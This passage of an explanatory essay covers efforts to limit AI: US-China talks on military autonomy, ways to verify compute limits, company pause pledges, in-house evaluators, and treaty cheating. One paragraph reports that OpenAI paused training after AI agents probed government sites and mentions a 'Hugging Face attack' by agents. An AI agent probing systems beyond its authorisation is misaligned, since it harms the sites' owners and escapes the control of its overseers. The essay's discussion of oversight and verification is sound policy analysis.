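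On Thursday in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, the United States accepted that AI should not act alone in major military actions. By Saturday in Geneva, it had helped to prevent a commitment to binding rules on the subject. The two positions are consistent only if "major" excludes most of what drones do, or if Washington is content with a principle that nobody can enforce.

Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Washington tightened its chip export rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, which supports his view. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

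### Could inspectors count AI?

Several countries have promised to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker power that was losing ground. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see inside such a system, so these promises depend almost entirely on each country's self-interest.

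A limit on building more powerful AI would be easier to check in one respect, because training the largest models takes huge data centres, which show up on satellite images and use as much electricity as a city. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle count them at the factory, though the counts would be rough because smugglers move chips after they leave.

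Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The same data centre could answer customers' questions by day and train a forbidden model at night. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and that the developer show inspectors a training record that could have produced it. Nobody has tried this between rival countries. A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it.

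Inspectors checking compliance can also gather intelligence. An accurate list of a country's data centres would help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help to monitor arms agreements, but both sides would have to trust the AI, and an opponent could easily manipulate today's systems.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on law and technology, gives historical reasons for modest hopes of agreement. It discusses a history of campaigns between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation, and then atomic energy, under international control. Both efforts failed. On atomic energy, the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. But governments did later accept less ambitious oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power.

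### Will AI companies slow down together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company four months later.

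In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). In the table, this was a refusal to accept the payoff of 0.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. Sam Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta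 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The companies therefore promised a way to check a limit before anyone had agreed on one. A company gives up little by inviting in evaluators, but could lose customers if it slows down alone. Slowing down together is legally awkward too, since a pact among competitors to delay products can look like a cartel. The government would probably have to approve it.

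Companies sometimes stop alone when their own system frightens them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and paused more in late September, according to the Associated Press's "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026). These pauses fit the top row of the detection table, where racing alone isn't worth much. Stopping alone protects people only from dangers that a company notices in time.

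Employees have pressed for limits as well. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish people who raise concerns. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Recently departed employees then gave evidence to New York's city council in October. Staff know when their employer breaks a promise and can expose it, and a company could keep a training run secret only if dozens of people stayed silent.

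Trump at first rejected limits, saying by 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs", September 2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies, which sets no limit on speed. On 9 September, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules", September 2026). The payoffs would lead a worried company to ask for a law, though large companies may also like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

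Evaluators inside a company could check far more than any foreign inspector, because they could read training logs, watch tests and talk to staff. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, which includes a count of agents and messages, shows how much outsiders can reconstruct with good access. But the company decides what evaluators see and whether they may publish it, unless the law requires otherwise. Judging the pace of development is harder still. Outsiders can see release dates but not how a company uses an unreleased model, so they must rely on companies' own figures.

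### Do limits only help cheats?

The best argument against limits is that only honest countries and companies keep them, so an agreement gives an advantage to the ones that worry everyone most. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme when the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

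That case is less damaging than it looks because the Soviet Union got little visible advantage over the United States, which could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. How much a country gains by cheating depends on what else the honest side has. A country without autonomous drones is in a much better position if it has good air defences and jammers.

Whether a limit is safe to accept also depends on how fast the honest side can catch up if the other cheats. Russia and Ukraine have shown that catching up can be quick with drones, so a country that had kept its engineers and its research could probably recover from a surprise. A lead in AI research might be harder to close if AI speeds up the next round of research. Limits on drones may therefore be safer to accept than limits on the most advanced models, even though the models' data centres are easier to find.

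Members can also leave, as Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. Their departures show that honest governments don't have to stay in an agreement that endangers them, though critics see them as proof that the treaty failed when it mattered. The weakness is that leaving requires six months' notice, and a member at war when the notice runs out has to wait until the fighting ends.

The objection is strongest against an American limit that leaves China out. The best American and Chinese models are close in quality, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for a long time. A joint limit would avoid this problem if each side could verify that the other was complying. Trump's change of position in November suggests that he found a shared limit easier to accept than a national one.

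Some limits benefit a government even if its rival cheats. A government that refuses to let AI launch its nuclear weapons avoids the risk of its own system starting a war by mistake. If a rival broke the same limit, copying the rival would add a second system that could make that mistake.
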